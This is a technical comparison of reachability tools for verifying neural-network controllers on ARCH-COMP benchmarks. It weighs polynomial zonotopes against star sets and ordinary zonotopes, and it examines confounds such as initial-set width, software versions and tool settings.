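CROWN-Reach verified all eleven instances, CORA ten and JuliaReach nine. CROWN-Reach was fastest on five, JuliaReach on four and CORA on two. The earlier claim that polynomial zonotopes are faster on almost every benchmark therefore no longer holds for CORA. No tool verified spacecraft docking or CartPole for the full initial set.

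Of CORA's two fastest results, the one on the robust navigation controller is weaker evidence for polynomial zonotopes. That controller comes from set-based training with zonotopes, which may favour CORA over tools that use other enclosures.

The quadrotor result is more convincing. CORA took about a hundredth of the time CROWN-Reach needed, although CROWN-Reach analysed its 1,024 parts in parallel. JuliaReach could prove the specification only for a much smaller initial set, in which six state variables vary by 0.008 instead of 0.8. Covering the full initial set would take $100^6$, or a trillion, boxes of that size. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but splitting all six variables quickly becomes impractical.

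### Star sets against polynomial zonotopes

The competition's most recent results for star sets are in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which lists the following times for NNV and CORA, run on the same server.

| Benchmark | NNV | Parts in NNV | CORA | NNV time divided by CORA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 25 s | none reported | 9.7 s | 2.6 |
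| ACC | 27 s | none reported | 3.1 s | 8.7 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 118 s | 384 | 6.0 s | 20 |
| TORA, tanh | 64 s | 768 | 3.2 s | 20 |
| Single pendulum | 99 s | 1,400 | 3.8 s | 26 |
| Navigation, robust | 405 s | not stated | 2.0 s | 204 |
| Unicycle | unknown | – | 8.1 s | – |
| Attitude control | unknown | – | 3.4 s | – |
| Quadrotor | unknown | – | 30 s | – |
| Navigation, standard | unknown | – | 423 s | – |

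CORA was faster throughout and verified four more instances than NNV. Neither tool verified the less robust double pendulum controller.

This comparison is unusually direct because both tools are written in MATLAB and NNV uses CORA for the plant. But the tools may use different plant settings and pass commands to the plant differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the set format.

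The differences between the tools fit the examples above. NNV comes closest to CORA on ReLU TORA and ACC, where the networks have ReLU neurons and the plants are almost linear. The only nonlinear terms are $0.1\sin x_3$ in TORA and a small air drag term in ACC. The triangle relaxation is tight here, and the plant hardly bends the set. The single pendulum also has a ReLU controller, but its plant is more strongly nonlinear, and NNV had to divide the initial set into 1,400 parts.

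The same competition also allows a comparison between star sets, used by NNV, and ordinary zonotopes, used by JuliaReach. On ReLU TORA, NNV took 25 seconds and JuliaReach took 232, because JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 boxes. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that JuliaReach had difficulty controlling the approximation error for this controller. But with the sigmoid and tanh controllers, JuliaReach took less than half a second without splitting the initial set, while NNV split it into hundreds of parts and took one to two minutes. NNV loses its main advantage on these controllers because the triangle relaxation applies only to ReLU neurons.

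### Which features of a benchmark matter

#### The size of the initial set

In the 2026 results, the width of the initial set goes a long way towards explaining which tools had to split it.

| Benchmark | Width of the initial set | Control cycles | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 0.01 | 30 | polynomials of degree 3 |
| Unicycle | 0.01 to 0.05 | 50 | sine and cosine |
| TORA, sigmoid and tanh | 0.02 to 0.03 | 10 | almost linear |
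| TORA, ReLU | 0.1 | 20 | almost linear |
| Single pendulum | 0.175 and 0.2 | 20 | one sine |
| Navigation | 0.2 in two of four variables | 30 | sine and cosine |
| Double pendulum | 0.3 | 20 | fractions |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 in six of twelve variables | 50 | products, fractions, sine, cosine and tangent |

In the first three rows, only JuliaReach split an initial set, and only for the unicycle. At widths of 0.1 or more, CROWN-Reach split the initial set in every case except the single pendulum, and JuliaReach either split it or failed in every case except the robust navigation controller.

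Linearization error grows quadratically with the width of the set. If a variable deviates from the centre by at most 0.01, the square of that deviation is at most 0.0001, or 1% of the linear term. If it deviates by up to 0.4, the square reaches 0.16, or 40% of the linear term. Polynomial zonotopes can store these quadratic terms, but on a narrow set the terms are too small to be worth the extra computation.

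The width of the initial set has no effect if there is little nonlinearity. In the adaptive cruise control (ACC) benchmark, the initial position of the car ahead varies by 20 metres, but no tool reported splitting the initial set, and JuliaReach was fastest.

#### The activation function

On TORA, JuliaReach took 66 seconds for the ReLU controller and under 0.2 seconds for the smooth ones. The gap may not be due to ReLU alone, because the ReLU controller also has a wider initial set and has to be safe for 20 seconds instead of 5.

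JuliaReach's 240 boxes make it possible to separate these effects. Each box is 0.02 to 0.033 wide in every variable, about as wide as the entire initial set for the smooth controllers. JuliaReach verified one box over 20 control cycles in 0.27 seconds, or 0.014 seconds per cycle, compared with 0.012 to 0.015 seconds per cycle for the smooth controllers. For sets of similar size, the ReLU controller was therefore no slower to analyse per cycle. Almost all the additional time came from analysing 240 boxes over twice as many cycles.

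The activation function may still matter. The ReLU approximation error could be why JuliaReach needed such small boxes, and no one has published competition times for the smooth controllers with a wider initial set.

#### Nonlinearity of the plant

The quadrotor result suggests that polynomial zonotopes are most useful when the initial set is wide and the plant is strongly nonlinear. The less robust double pendulum also has both properties, but only the tools that split its initial set could verify it. The fractions in its equations limit how wide a set a Taylor expansion can handle, regardless of the set format.

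CORA also ran for only 5.6 seconds, whereas JuliaReach spent 825 seconds on 72 boxes. CORA failed with the settings its developers chose, but this does not show that polynomial zonotopes would fail on smaller boxes.

#### Control frequency and depth

The number of control cycles alone does not explain the differences. The unicycle and the quadrotor both have 50 cycles, but JuliaReach verified only the unicycle. Over CartPole's 500 cycles, errors may accumulate enough to dominate, but CartPole is only one benchmark.

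The competition provides very little evidence about deep networks. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none of its controllers has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. ACC has one of the deepest controllers but is among the easiest benchmarks. Quadratic approximations add generators, which could become a bigger problem in deeper networks.

### Separating the set format from the tool

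#### Software and hardware

JuliaReach's results show how much running time can change while the set format stays the same. Between 2025 and 2026, its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries, partly because updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. On the benchmarks below, the server and the number of parts stayed the same.

| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
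| Double pendulum, less robust | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Unicycle | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |

Software changes alone made JuliaReach up to 3.5 times as fast on these benchmarks, though it became slower on two of them. Differences of this size between tools are therefore weak evidence about the sets they use. In the 2026 table, the differences among all three tools on the unicycle and attitude control benchmarks are in this range. The factor of 100 between CORA and CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor is much too large to dismiss for this reason.

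Parallel computation can make a larger difference. The server has 64 processor cores, but JuliaReach analysed its 240 TORA boxes one after another. Each box took 0.27 seconds, so analysing 64 at a time would take just over a second in the ideal case, compared with CORA's 9 seconds. CROWN-Reach already runs its parts in parallel, so its times understate its total computation.

Short run times also depend on the programming language and on fixed start-up time. If CORA's times include its initial simulations, part of the gap on benchmarks like TORA comes from those simulations rather than from the set representation.

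#### Settings

JuliaReach's developers, like CORA's, adjusted their settings for each benchmark. For example, they set the error tolerance for the plant to $10^{-9}$ for the pendulums and 0.1 for the quadrotor.

JuliaReach can use curved sets, but it did not do so in these runs, which affects what the comparison means. Its parameter `orderQ` limits the powers of the state variables in the Taylor model, and Sasaki and colleagues list a value of 1 wherever they give it. The polynomials are then linear in the starting state of each step. Apart from uncertainty in the coefficients, a linear polynomial plus a remainder box describes an ordinary zonotope.

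This makes the quadrotor a more direct test of ordinary zonotopes against polynomial ones than you would expect from the names of the formats. It also means JuliaReach's failure doesn't show that higher-order Taylor models would fail.

Sasaki and colleagues do not list the degree of CORA's neuron approximations on each benchmark, so a "verified" result from CORA might rely on quadratic approximations, or on linear ones combined with a quadratic expansion of the plant. The competition's scripts are public, so anyone can check them.

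#### Different versions of the problem

The tools do not always solve the same problem. In 2026, immrax verified TORA with the sigmoid and tanh controllers in about 0.04 seconds, faster than JuliaReach, but it assumed that the controller acts continuously. For attitude control, this assumption may also change the verdict. The results table for immrax lists a violation, but the accompanying text describes the benchmark as verified.

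The unicycle benchmark adds a disturbance of up to 0.0001 to the acceleration. JuliaReach's developers treated it as an unknown constant. If the disturbance can vary over time, as in the definition of the reachable set used by Kochdumper and colleagues, JuliaReach's proof covers only some of the possible disturbances. Its 0.9-second lead over CORA on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it is faster.

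#### Experiments that change less at once

An experiment that isolates the effect of the set format would change only the format and keep the tool, network, plant algorithm, time step and initial set the same. Althoff's experiment on the mitochondria model comes close, but its plant has no network. Polynomial zonotopes helped in that experiment mainly by avoiding splits.

Of the experiments described here, Ladner and Althoff's quadrotor experiment comes closest to comparing set formats in a complete control loop. They changed only the degree of the neuron approximations, and the proof failed when all of them were linear. This supports the view that curved terms matter on this benchmark, and differences between tools don't affect the comparison. But the experiment tests the approximation inside the network, not the set format, because a polynomial zonotope can still store the curved terms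 from the plant when the neuron approximations are linear.
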